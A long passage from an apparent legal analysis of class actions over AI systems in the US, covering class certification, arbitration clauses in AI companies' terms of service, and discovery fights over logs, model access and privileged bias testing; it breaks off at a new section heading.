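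Other rulings from 2026 suggest that it matters a good deal whether the company knows who its users are and whether its software sends the same thing each time. *CIPA Tracking Cases Hit Class Certification* (Kiefer, Landis and Thomassen, 2026) compares two decisions from the same week in July. Magnite, an advertising company, gave each browser an identifying code but did not know whose browser it was. A person had to find the code and give it to Magnite before the company could search its records. The users had also visited many websites with different privacy notices, and the judge refused to certify a class. Adventist Health, a hospital group, had a patient portal with passwords, so it knew who had logged in. The patients offered evidence that the tracking code sent the same basic information whenever someone used the portal, and that it worked deterministically when someone submitted a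 health questionnaire. A California appeals court reversed a decision refusing them class status.

The presence of the same code on the page is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. In September a federal judge refused to certify a class of visitors to Rack Room Shoes' website and also dismissed the named plaintiffs' own claims, because they had no reliable evidence that the code had intercepted anything of theirs. Kiefer and colleagues explain that too many things determine whether a tracker fires and what it collects. Another judge called the common evidence against Planned Parenthood "speculation and conjecture", according to Law360's *Class Cert. Denied In Planned Parenthood Tracking Tech Row*. Lawyers suing over a chatbot's data collection would do well to test it on their own clients' accounts first.

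When the proof succeeds, the class can recover a large sum. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reports that a judge has agreed to approve a $59.5 million settlement of class claims that a menstrual-tracking app shared health data with Google.

### Deceptive advertising

A company may describe an AI system to all its customers in the same words even when the system behaves differently for each of them. For years Tesla's website said its cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. In August 2025 Judge Rita Lin certified classes of California drivers who had bought the "Full Self-Driving" package and whom Tesla could not send to arbitration. Whether the cars lacked the sensors for that level of autonomy had the same answer for every class member, regardless of how any particular car had driven.

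Exposure was the weaker element, since people who never saw a statement can't easily argue that it misled them. Tesla runs little conventional advertising and pointed out that buyers might have missed its blog posts and Elon Musk's remarks. But it sells its cars directly, largely through its own website, and Judge Lin thought it reasonable to infer that buyers had seen the claim there. The same inference may apply to a company that reaches its customers through a single app or website, as most chatbot companies do.

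The injury in such a case is that buyers paid too much, so a driver whose car never made a mistake may have the same complaint as one whose car nearly hit a truck. California's consumer laws also judge a statement largely by how a reasonable consumer would understand it. An ordinary fraud claim is harder to bring as a group because each buyer must have relied on the statement. In a case about "light" cigarettes, a federal appeals court in New York considered reliance "too individualized to admit of common proof", as Forster (2026) notes in *Personalized pricing lawsuits face uphill battle for class certification*. Some smokers had presumably chosen light cigarettes for the taste, rather than because of anything the sellers said.

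Chatbot companies are beginning to face advertising claims of this sort. A proposed class action accuses Anthropic of misleading customers about how much they could use the most expensive versions of Claude. A judge narrowed the case but found the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. The decision lets the suit continue but doesn't settle whether the customers can sue as a class.

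A deception claim puts only limited pressure on a company to improve its system. Tesla could reduce its future legal exposure by improving the software or by describing it more modestly, and in 2024 it added the word "Supervised" to the product's name.

### Insurance decisions

Insurers use algorithms to decide which claims to pay, question or refuse, usually with a person involved. That person's discretion can create the same problem that defeated the women who sued Wal-Mart. If an algorithm only advises a hundred doctors and each doctor decides independently, proving that the advice was bad does not prove why a particular doctor refused to pay.

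One way around this is to sue over the process the insurer promised. UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict, which compares an elderly patient with earlier patients to estimate how long they will need nursing care after leaving hospital. Families sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company cut off care based on these estimates and overrode the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth said the program guides care and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The company had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. If an algorithm made them instead, UnitedHealth broke the same promise to every affected member, including those who would have lost their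 coverage anyway.

The more closely a human reviewer examines each claim, the weaker the link between the software's output and the final decision. Cigna, another large insurer, used a system called PxDx to compare a patient's diagnosis with a list of procedures that it accepted for that diagnosis. When the two did not match, a company doctor signed the refusal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. If the reported average is right, the doctors' judgment can hardly have varied enough to make the refusals individual decisions. Cigna said that the system was simple sorting software that sped up payments. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the patients' lawsuit go ahead.

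A group must still show that the challenged method caused the denial of each member's claim. In *Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), patients argued that an insurer's written guidelines on mental health care were stricter than its policies allowed. They asked the court to order the insurer to reconsider their claims. That remedy would not have required the court to decide who had needed treatment. The Ninth Circuit threw out their classes over denied benefits, partly because the insurer had denied some members' claims for reasons unrelated to the challenged guidelines. Patients who sue over an algorithm could face the same problem if a reviewer had an independent reason to deny a claim.

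The suit against State Farm concerns an earlier stage of claims handling. Black homeowners allege that the company's fraud-screening algorithms sent their claims for extra scrutiny more often than white homeowners' claims. They relied on a survey of about 800 policyholders, in which Black respondents were 39% more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork. In September 2023 a federal judge in Illinois allowed one claim under the Fair Housing Act to continue. If the algorithm decides who has to submit extra paperwork, the delay harms the homeowner before an adjuster uses any discretion, even if the adjuster later pays in full. But the survey is weak evidence that the algorithm decides this, because it measured what homeowners experienced, not what the software did. The rulings against the three insurers also came early in the litigation and did not decide whether any of the plaintiffs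 could sue as a group.

### Personalized pricing

Some online sellers use a model to predict the most that a customer will pay, based on data such as browsing history, location and device type, and then adjust the price or the discount. The model is the same for every customer, but it is built to treat them differently. Forster, whose law firm represents companies, expects buyers to struggle because "the same algorithm that creates the common question also generates the individualized answers".

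The buyers' best comparison is with price-fixing. Courts have certified classes of customers who paid different prices to a cartel, because all of them were victims of one scheme and an expert could estimate the overcharge. But a cartel raises prices for nearly everyone, whereas personalization lowers them for some. Suppose a shop that had to charge everyone the same would ask $100, and its model instead asks between $80 and $130. Then

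loss = price paid − $100

for buyers who paid more than $100, and nothing for the rest. Since the shop knows what each customer paid, the subtraction itself is easy. The trouble is the $100, a price that the shop never charged and that two experts may estimate quite differently. Moving it to $110 would turn everyone who paid $105 from a victim into a beneficiary.

A court may refuse to certify a class if many of its members may not have been injured. Forster cites a rail freight surcharge case in which an appeals court upheld such a refusal because at least 2,037 members would have needed individual decisions about whether they had suffered any injury. In a pricing case, lawyers might avoid this problem by limiting the class to customers who paid well above any plausible uniform price, though this would exclude customers who paid close to that price.

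A claim that the seller failed to disclose how it set prices would suit a group lawsuit better. New York now requires sellers to disclose certain algorithmic pricing, and a seller that leaves out the notice leaves it out for every buyer. If a law let each buyer recover a fixed sum for the missing notice, a pricing case would look much like a biometric one. For now, the attorneys general of California and New York are investigating more than private plaintiffs are, and courts have only begun to consider whether these buyers can form a class.

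### The claims that reach court

If the choice of claim matters as much as these cases suggest, class actions over AI should cluster around privacy and consumer protection. For a rough check, we can use *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026). Yu, Hutson and their colleagues searched a government database for federal court opinions that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages, and kept 559 from 2006 to 2026 after removing irrelevant ones. In 217 of these, AI mattered only because of its use in the legal process, such as when someone filed a document written by a chatbot. Class actions were involved in 37 of the other 342 opinions, or about 11%. That is about a quarter of the 150 opinions with individuals as plaintiffs.

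Of the 37, 25 relied on consumer protection statutes, 16 on privacy claims and 9 on tort law, which covers negligence and most injuries. These add up to more than 37 because a suit can combine several claims. Discrimination accounted for only 22 of the 342 opinions in the whole collection, or about 6%, while unfair discrimination and unequal performance make up about 15% of the entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of reported harms.

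These figures count opinions, so they don't measure what share of AI lawsuits are class actions. A long case may produce several opinions, and one that settles early or goes to arbitration may produce none. The search also missed opinions that use only the word "algorithm", probably including many insurance and pricing cases, and it did not cover state courts. A language model assigned most of the categories, although its choices closely matched those of human readers on a sample of 50. The gap between 25 and 9 is wide enough to suggest a real preference for consumer claims over injury claims, but a different search could easily change the size of the gap.

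People may suffer harm when a company uses an AI system on them, but their lawyers often sue over earlier conduct, such as how the company collected data or what it said in its marketing. Yu and Hutson suggest they do this because existing law has clearer rules for that conduct and sometimes provides fixed damages. Copyright gives plaintiffs a similar option. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a case brought by book authors, the alleged wrong was the copying of books itself.

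Uniform behavior helps plaintiffs most when the company's conduct is itself the violation, because proving what the company did then proves most of the case. It helps least with personal injuries, including the deaths that families blame on chatbots, because each family must still show what caused its own loss, even after proving a shared defect. Claims of biased hiring fall in between. The claims that uniform behavior helps most may do little to make AI systems behave better. For example, Apple could satisfy the Illinois law by asking permission before it scans a face, without changing how its software recognizes faces.

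## Getting past arbitration clauses

Even people whose claims are well suited to a group lawsuit may have agreed never to bring one. Opening an account with an AI company usually means accepting its terms of service. These may include an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator, and a class waiver, a promise to bring claims only as an individual. A company facing a class action asks the judge to enforce these terms at the start of the case, usually before anyone has examined the AI system. If the judge agrees, the class action normally ends there, however uniform the system's behavior was.

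### Three Supreme Court rulings

Under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, courts must enforce an agreement to arbitrate unless it has a flaw that would undo any contract, such as fraud. California's courts used to find such a flaw in many class waivers. They generally refused to enforce a waiver in a standard consumer contract if the company had allegedly cheated large numbers of people out of small sums.

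Vincent and Liza Concepcion had a complaint of that kind. AT&T advertised free phones and then charged the couple $30.22 in sales tax on them. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Arbitration Act overrides California's rule. The majority thought that class procedures would make arbitration slower, more formal and riskier for the company, so a state could not require them. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, quoted another judge's remark that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30" to argue that people would not pursue such small claims individually.

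In American Express v. Italian Colors (2013), merchants accused the card company of using its market power to impose high fees. To prove this they needed an economist's study that would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, while the most any one of them could recover was $38,549. The Court enforced the class waiver anyway, reasoning that each merchant still had the right to pursue the claim, even if doing so wasn't worth the money. AI cases could easily present the same problem. A user who lost $200 because of a model's hidden bias would still have the right to arbitrate, but it wouldn't make sense to do so if testing the model for that bias cost $500,000.

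In Epic Systems v. Lewis (2018), the Court extended this approach to employment. Workers argued that federal labor law protected their right to act together, including in court. The Court held, again by five to four, that an employer could require each worker to arbitrate alone, which rules out both collective and class actions.

### What the AI companies' terms require

The large AI companies differ on arbitration clauses. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require arbitration, while Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) send disputes to court. SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which makes the Grok chatbot, also prefers court but wants users to sue individually, according to its *Terms of Service* (2026).

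| Company | Date of terms | Where disputes go | Class waiver | Opt-out from arbitration | Most a user can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 1, 2026 | Arbitration, except small claims | Yes | Within 30 days of opening an account or of a change to the arbitration terms | $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic | October 8, 2025 | Courts in San Francisco | No | No arbitration clause | $100 or six months' payments, whichever is greater |
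| Google | July 30, 2026 | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | No | No arbitration clause | $200 or 12 months' payments, whichever is greater |
| SpaceXSI | October 27, 2026 | Courts in two Texas counties; arbitration if that clause fails | Yes | None | $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater |

Meta's rules depend on the product. Its general terms send disputes to courts in northern California, as quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in such terms. But Meta's terms for Facebook View, an app for its AI glasses, require individual arbitration and waive class actions, though users can opt out. The Meta AI assistant has its own terms, which Meta has split into four regional versions, according to Somantix Ledger's *The Rest*. Two people with similar complaints about Meta's AI could therefore have different rights if only one of them was using the glasses.

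The limits on damages apply only as far as the law allows, and Google's and SpaceXSI's limits don't apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. A $100 limit protects a company less from a class action than from an individual claim. One user with at most $100 to gain has little reason to sue, but a million users could still recover $100 million together.

SpaceXSI's class waiver is less certain to be enforced than OpenAI's. The Supreme Court upheld class waivers in arbitration agreements, so its rulings do not clearly protect a waiver in a contract like SpaceXSI's, which sends disputes to court. State contract law would matter more, and under SpaceXSI's terms that is Texas law. The terms also require users to bring federal claims within a year of the events, which is a short time if a fault in a model takes months to discover.

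OpenAI's opt-out lets users keep their right to sue, but they have to learn about the arbitration clause, find the form and send it within 30 days, probably long before anything has gone wrong. Those who miss the deadline need another way around the clause.

### Users who never properly agreed

A company cannot enforce terms that a user never accepted. Judge Beth Labson Freeman applied this rule in Skaggs v. X.AI on August 13, 2026, when she refused to move a privacy suit over Grok from California to Texas. Austin Skaggs had sued on behalf of everyone in the United States who had typed queries into Grok's website. The clause chose a Texas court rather than an arbitrator, but the company would have to prove agreement to an arbitration clause in much the same way.

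Courts sort online contracts by how users accept them, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* explains. Under a "browsewrap", a visitor supposedly agrees just by using the site, and courts rarely enforce it. A "clickwrap" requires the user to click a button or tick a box, and courts usually enforce it. Grok used something in between, a "sign-in wrap", which tells users that signing up or sending a message counts as agreement. Courts enforce these terms if a reasonable user would see the notice.

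Judge Freeman thought that a reasonable user of Grok would not notice the terms. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* describes a black sign-up page with four buttons, a line just below them for people who already had an account, and a gray notice of the terms at the very bottom. Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, explains the judge's view that new users would stop reading at the line about existing accounts because it did not apply to them. On the chat screen, the notice was again at the bottom, far below the text box, and its links were not underlined.

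The argument that a sign-up page didn't properly inform users of the terms could get more people past arbitration than any other, since the page is uniform. If it failed to inform one user, it probably failed to inform most others who saw it. The company can still look for differences among users, because pages change over time and between phones and computers, and some users know about the terms anyway. PPC Land lists five earlier rulings that enforced similar Texas clauses for xAI or its affiliate X. In two of them, the plaintiffs had conceded that they saw the terms.

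OpenAI may face the same test. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes a proposed class action from May 2026 over the alleged sharing of ChatGPT queries with other companies. The case could involve millions of people and $5,000 per violation. ChatGPT's home page has a notice at the bottom that anyone who sends a message agrees to the terms, but the firm points out that a user could send a message without reading the notice. Unlike Grok's chat screen, though, ChatGPT's page underlines the link to the terms.

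A company can block this way out of arbitration for new users by adding a checkbox, and Goldman considers the necessary changes trivially easy. But a checkbox doesn't make a clause enforceable if it has other defects. Two days before the Grok ruling, in Trimble v. Entrata, a federal appeals court refused to send tenants to arbitration even though they had ticked a box to accept a rent-payment website's terms. The company could change the terms at any time without notice, so under Maryland law its own promise to arbitrate didn't bind it. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that seriously disadvantage users. SpaceXSI promises only to update the date at the top of the page and treats continued use as agreement, so its clause would be more vulnerable if Texas courts reasoned the same way.

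### Minors

In California, as in most states, people under 18 can cancel ("disaffirm") most contracts, either before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. This could help teenagers who use chatbots get out of arbitration clauses, as many of them accepted the terms without a parent. OpenAI and SpaceXSI both accept users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, while Anthropic requires users to be at least 18.

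A court may leave it to an arbitrator to decide whether the cancellation works. Goldman's *Video Game Addiction Case Mostly Sent to Arbitration* describes a suit against Roblox and other game companies in which a mother argued that her children were too young for the contracts to bind them. The court treated this as a defense for the arbitrator to consider, so the children had to raise it in arbitration. National Law Review reports that another court sent children's privacy claims against Roblox to arbitration in 2026 because the sign-up notice was clear. Roblox had placed it immediately below the button and mentioned arbitration in it.

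OpenAI's users seem better placed, because its terms leave disputes about whether the arbitration agreement is enforceable to the courts of San Francisco. A teenager could therefore make this argument to a judge. SpaceXSI's terms are written to bind the parent as well as the child. A parent who has agreed to them may have trouble suing over their own losses, even if the child can cancel them.

### People who never signed

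Arbitration depends on consent, so a clause generally does not bind someone who never accepted it. In the suit against the game companies, one of three children had never agreed to any terms, and that child's claims stayed in court. The clauses also do not bind attorneys general, who have not signed them.

Job applicants rejected by a screening system often have no contract with the company that built it. But an employer can ask applicants to sign an arbitration agreement with it. OpenAI's *Applicant Arbitration Agreement* covers claims about applying and being selected for jobs at OpenAI itself, and includes a class waiver. If many employers did the same, applicants could lose the right to sue those employers as a group before any model had scored them.

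Relatives who blame a chatbot for a death may have two claims. The first belonged to the person who died and passes to the estate, along with any arbitration clause that person accepted. The second is the relatives' own claim for wrongful death, and states disagree about whether the clause covers it. California generally lets relatives who signed nothing bring this claim in court, but the Texas Supreme Court held in 2009 that the dead person's agreement binds them too. A family's right to a jury may therefore depend on which state's law governs the chatbot's terms.

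AI systems can also harm people who weren't using them, such as a man attacked by a chatbot user or a woman whose face Grok puts in a sexual image. These people may not have an account. If the woman does have one, SpaceXSI's terms cover disputes over "your or others' use of the Service", including disputes with affiliates such as X. So an account she opened to read the news could affect her claim over an image a stranger made. KQED reports that people suing over such images dispute that they ever agreed to these terms, including a version the company introduced during the lawsuit. One of them opened his account in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later revisions. Some of these victims may also benefit from a 2022 federal law that lets people avoid arbitration clauses in sexual assault and sexual harassment disputes. Lawmakers have proposed wider exemptions.

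### Defendants outside the contract

People can also sue a company that is not a party to the terms they accepted. ChatGPT Plus subscribers sued Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and cloud provider, alleging that it secretly made OpenAI use only its cloud computing and so raised the price of ChatGPT. In April, Microsoft asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to dismiss the claims or send them to arbitration (Miller 2026, *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed*). The court denied arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

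The opposite happened to a customer of Keeps, an online seller of hair-loss treatments. He accepted terms that included an arbitration clause, then sued only Twilio, whose software had allegedly received the health information he entered. Inside Class Actions' *California federal court allows software vendor to enforce website operators arbitration agreement* (2025) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria let Twilio enforce the clause because the customer could not "skirt its agreement with Keeps by suing only Twilio". Judges can allow this under a doctrine called equitable estoppel when a claim relies on the contract, or when the outside company's alleged wrong is closely connected to it.

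This way out of arbitration matters to people who encounter a model through another company's product, such as a bank's customer-service bot or an employer's hiring site. The developer controls the model's weights, and therefore the mechanism that all these people share, but the deployer usually writes the terms they see. A claim that the developer trained a dangerous model has little to do with those terms, whereas a claim that the developer received customers' data through the deployer's website looks much more like the claim against Twilio.

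### Public injunctions

California law offers another way past an arbitration clause when a customer seeks a public injunction, which is an order whose main purpose is to protect the general public from future unlawful conduct. In McGill v. Citibank (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot leave a customer without any forum in which to seek one. The Ninth Circuit later held that the Arbitration Act does not override this rule.

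Without getting a class certified, a single user with a claim under California's consumer protection laws can ask for a court order that benefits the public. The order would protect future users, but past victims would receive no money. An order to stop advertising a chatbot as safe for children would probably qualify as public, since anyone might see the advertisement. An order to retrain the chatbot is less likely to qualify. In Hodges v. Comcast (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a request about cable customers' data was not public, because it would benefit only those customers. The chatbot user's lawyers could reply that a service open to anyone with a web browser comes closer to serving the public.

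OpenAI's terms allow a court to consider a public injunction, but only after an arbitrator has finished with the user's own claim. By then the company may have replaced the model that the user complained about.

### Turning the clause against the company

If none of these ways out of the clause works, lawyers can turn to mass arbitration. A law firm advertises for people with the same complaint, signs each one up as a client, and sends the company the notice its terms require. Under OpenAI's terms, that notice begins a 60-day period of informal negotiation, in which either side can insist on a separate settlement conference for each person. The firm then files all the demands with the arbitration body, which bills the company. The company can pay and defend each case, challenge the filings, or settle.

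The food-delivery company DoorDash found out in 2020 how expensive this can be. It owed the American Arbitration Association (AAA) $1,900 for each courier who filed a demand, and balked at paying. A federal judge ordered it to arbitrate with 5,010 of them, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees alone. If N people file demands and the company owes a fee of f for each, then

total fees = N × f.

At DoorDash's rate, 10,000 demands would cost a company $19 million in fees. Claims worth $100 each would total only $1 million, so the company might rationally settle even weak ones to avoid the fees. The AAA now charges a flat fee to open a mass arbitration and further fees as individual cases advance, which reduces what a company must pay at the start.

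OpenAI's terms greatly reduce this pressure. When the same or similar lawyers file 25 or more similar demands within 90 days, the company's chosen arbitration body, National Arbitration and Mediation, handles them in batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. The 10,000 demands become 200 batches. At $1,900 a batch, the total falls from $19 million to $380,000, or $38 per person, which is less than the $100 each claim is worth. The arbitration body might charge more for a batch than for a single case, but even at ten times the rate the total would be $3.8 million.

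Companies can also write arbitration rules that courts won't enforce. Live Nation, which owns the ticket seller Ticketmaster, moved its customers' disputes to a new arbitration provider, whose rules let an arbitrator decide a few test cases and apply the results to everyone else. In Heckman v. Live Nation (2024), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce this arrangement, partly because it would bind people who had no notice of the test cases and no chance to take part. The judges also held that the Arbitration Act does not protect such a procedure, because the Supreme Court in Concepcion had in mind arbitration between two parties. Courts seem more likely to enforce OpenAI's rule, because each batch gets its own hearing and nothing in the terms makes one batch's result binding on another.

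Amazon gave up arbitration in 2021, after lawyers had filed about 75,000 demands over its Echo speakers. It brought arbitration back on August 14, 2026, with a batching rule, according to PPC Land. In February 2026, Meta asked the judge in charge of the federal suits over social media addiction to take over a set of newly filed arbitration demands. *'The Shoe Is On The Other Foot'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge said she had no jurisdiction over them. She remarked that big companies keep demanding arbitration and then object when they find themselves in it.

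Mass arbitration gets some people paid, but it reaches few of those affected because a law firm has to find and sign up every person for whom it files a demand. A class action can include people who have never heard of it. A mass arbitration with 10,000 claimants would include about one in 90,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

### Whether uniform behavior helps in arbitration

Uniform AI behavior still makes evidence cheaper for each client. One user couldn't justify paying $1 million for a study of a model's faults, just as each merchant in Italian Colors couldn't justify paying for the economist's study. But a law firm with 10,000 clients could use the study in every case for $100 per client. This works only if the firm can reuse evidence across cases. SpaceXSI's fallback clause makes even the existence of an arbitration confidential, so its users' lawyers could have trouble reusing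 evidence.

A win in arbitration helps other users much less than a win in court. When a company fully contests an issue at trial and loses, a judge can sometimes stop it from contesting the same issue against the next person who sues. Arbitration awards seldom have that effect for outsiders, who may never learn of them. The company sees every award and can settle the cases it expects to lose.

Batching restores some of the benefits of a group lawsuit, because one finding about the model can resolve 50 claims. But arbitrators may disagree about the same model. If the evidence of a defect would persuade 60% of them, about 120 of 200 batches would win and 80 would lose. Some 4,000 people would then get nothing for the same fault that won awards for 6,000 others.

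The limit on remedies is a bigger problem for anyone who wants the AI system to behave better. OpenAI's terms allow only individual relief, such as a refund or compensation, but a fault in shared weights usually can't be fixed for one user without changing the model for everyone. An arbitrator can make the company pay but probably can't order it to retrain the model. If enough people file demands, the company may decide that retraining is cheaper, though batching the demands makes that less likely.

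### The case for arbitration

Defenders of these clauses argue that most people never had much to gain from a class action. An arbitrator can decide a small dispute by video in months, under simpler rules, and the customer doesn't need a lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *US Arbitration Organization Must Contend With Antitrust Suit* (2026) notes that large companies see private arbitrators as the cheaper choice, and in theory some of the savings reach customers through lower prices. Under AT&T's clause in Concepcion, the company paid the costs of any claim that wasn't frivolous, and a customer who won more than its last settlement offer received at least $7,500. The trial judge thought the Concepcions were better off under the clause than in a class action.

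The best-known evidence comes from a large 2015 study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which covered financial products such as credit cards and payday loans. In the arbitration cases filed in 2010 and 2011 where the bureau could determine what the arbitrator decided, 32 consumers won a total of $172,433 on their own claims, or about $5,400 each. Class settlements over five years paid at least $1.1 billion to 34 million people, or about $32 each. Defenders of arbitration cite the average payment, which was more than 150 times larger in arbitration, while critics cite the total paid, which was more than 6,000 times larger in class settlements.

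The averages are misleading, because people rarely go to arbitration over $32. Those who go tend to have larger losses, and many of them lose their cases. The 32 winners were about a fifth of the consumers whose claims an arbitrator decided. The totals are not a fair comparison either, since they cover different periods and many arbitrations end in private settlements that the study could not count. Still, the gap in the number of people who received anything is too large for these problems to explain. A quick individual hearing could be the better route for someone who lost $50,000 because an AI agent deleted the wrong files, if the limit on damages allowed it. But if a million people each lose $30 because of a chatbot, almost none of them will ask for a hearing.

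## Obtaining the logs, model versions and tests that show what the AI did

A group that stays in court still has to prove how the AI system behaved, and nearly all the evidence is on computers owned by the company it is suing or by that company's customers. American plaintiffs get it through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand documents and data from the other. The federal rules limit demands to material relevant to a claim and proportional to the needs of the case. A company has to hand over only what it possesses or controls.

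| Evidence | What it helps to prove | Who usually has it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model version in use | That group members faced the same mechanism | The developer | Trade secrets; retirement of old models |
| System prompt and settings | That customers did not change the behavior, or how they changed it | The deployer; for its own apps, the developer | Trade secrets; customer contracts; unrecorded changes |
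| Logs of interactions | What the system did, and how often | The developer, the deployer or both | Users' privacy; deletion; cost |
| Internal evaluations | The fault, and when the company knew of it | Whoever ran the tests | Attorney-client privilege; trade secrets |
| Records of who was exposed | Who belongs to the group | The company that holds the accounts | Privacy; customer contracts; removal of names |

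One company has all five when people use a chatbot through its developer's own app. With a hiring tool, the vendor has the model, while hundreds of employers may have the settings and the applications. This division of labor makes the system's behavior less uniform and also spreads the evidence across many organizations.

### How companies resist

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) wrote the fullest study of these disputes, *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*. They started with cases they knew, a casebook on algorithms and news reports, followed citations to and from them, and used AI-assisted legal search to find hard-to-find orders in court files. Since few AI lawsuits have reached a final judgment, they added older cases about automated tools. This method works well for collecting the arguments that companies use, but it can't show how often those arguments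 succeed, because the researchers picked the cases.

The company may argue that the plaintiffs don't need the material because a general description of its method is enough, its own validation studies settle the matter, or the software played only a minor part in a human decision. It may also argue that complying would be harmful because the material is a trade secret, would expose users, or would cost too much to produce. Together, these arguments can leave plaintiffs needing evidence to justify their request for evidence, a problem Cen and colleagues call the "privatization of proof".

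TrueAllele is a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, and defendants in criminal cases have often asked to see its source code. A full count of these disputes covers 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. A California court thought that published articles and patents explained the method well enough. A New Jersey court disagreed, partly because the program's developer had written six of the seven validation studies. The defense there could also point to a similar program, whose code ignored some data in a way that nobody could have discovered from the documentation. Criminal cases have their own rules on access, so this rate is a poor guide to civil suits, but courts could apply the same reasoning in them.

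The argument that a human made the decision is especially dangerous to a group because, if it succeeds, the members may lose access to evidence and will also have less in common. In a Canadian immigration case, *Mehrara v. Canada*, the government described its Chinook software as a way to display applicants' information to officers. The court accepted that the officer had decided freely and did not order the government to hand over the officer's working notes. The spreadsheets the software produced no longer existed, because the government deleted them daily. State Farm makes a similar argument against policyholders about its claims-screening tools.

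Access to the model or its code may not be enough to show what the AI did. Cen and colleagues list seven things that companies have and their opponents often lack: the model, the data, the documentation, the logs, expertise, computing power, and the infrastructure for running tests. When Houston teachers challenged an algorithm that rated their teaching, their expert saw part of the source code but still could not reproduce the scores. In the copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the publishers could search its training data. After the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching it, the programs and search results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other.

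Cen and colleagues' most useful observation is that one kind of access can often replace another. Applicants who cannot see a hiring model's weights may be able to prove the same thing by sending it enough test applications. The researchers build this into a test for judges. At the first step, the request fails if the plaintiffs can already prove their claim, or if they could not prove it even with everything the company has. The second step compares the request with the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged wrong:

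benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access.

The benefit is what the plaintiffs would have to spend to get equivalent access by other means, and the risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose querying a hiring model is worth $2 million to the plaintiffs and creates an expected loss of $100,000, a ratio of 20. Having the weights is worth $50 million to them, but handing the weights over creates a 1% chance of leaking a $10 billion secret, which is an expected loss of $100 million and a ratio of 0.5. The plaintiffs would be allowed to query the model but not to have the weights. At the third step, the company can offer an equally good substitute or let the jury assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the company's case.

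The arithmetic is less objective than it looks, because only the company can estimate the value of its secrets, and it has a strong incentive to estimate high. A judge would also struggle to decide at the first step what the plaintiffs could prove with evidence that nobody outside the company has seen. But a judge could still apply the idea behind the formula without using the formula itself, by asking what the plaintiffs need to prove and then finding the least harmful way to let them try.

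### Workday's privileged tests

A company's own tests would often be the quickest way to prove a fault. In Mobley v. Workday, the applicants asked for the data, code and results from Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on May 29, 2026, holding that all three were protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of discovery (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

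The applicants argued that privilege covers communications, and that code written by data scientists is not a communication with a lawyer. But Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for the tests, the purpose was to obtain legal advice, and Workday had never submitted the data to a regulator. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains that the judge relied on a 2004 case against the telephone company BellSouth, which held that raw data is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyze it can be, because they reveal the lawyer's thinking. The judge also rejected the applicants' arguments that Workday had given up the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet, by failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and by showing an outside auditor its test data for another tool. On June 24 District Judge Rita Lin left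 the ruling in place.

Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, recommends the decision to other companies as a roadmap. A company that follows it could have its lawyers test a model, learn that the model is biased, keep the results secret and still advertise that it tests for bias. The best argument for the privilege is that without it, cautious lawyers might advise companies not to test. That is plausible, but secret tests help applicants only if the company fixes what it finds. However, a company that tells a jury its tests found no bias risks having to produce them, and audits that a company runs for business or regulatory reasons are much harder to keep secret.

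Judge Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Workday's standard contract provides that the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content" (CDF Labor Law, 2026), and Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand. The applicants had subpoenaed some of the employers, but several told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to work this out among themselves. A year earlier, the applicants had asked for data on which groups the people in Workday's evaluation data belonged to, and the court accepted the company's answer that "no such data exists" (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California).

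The applicants won access to the workforce reports Workday filed with two federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring. The reports may show what the company knew about demographic gaps, but they are weak evidence about the software, since it's impossible to separate the tool's effect from everything else that shapes a workforce using one employer's figures.

The privilege ruling protects the tests Workday ran but not the model itself, so the applicants can still try to get access to the software and test it themselves.

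### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

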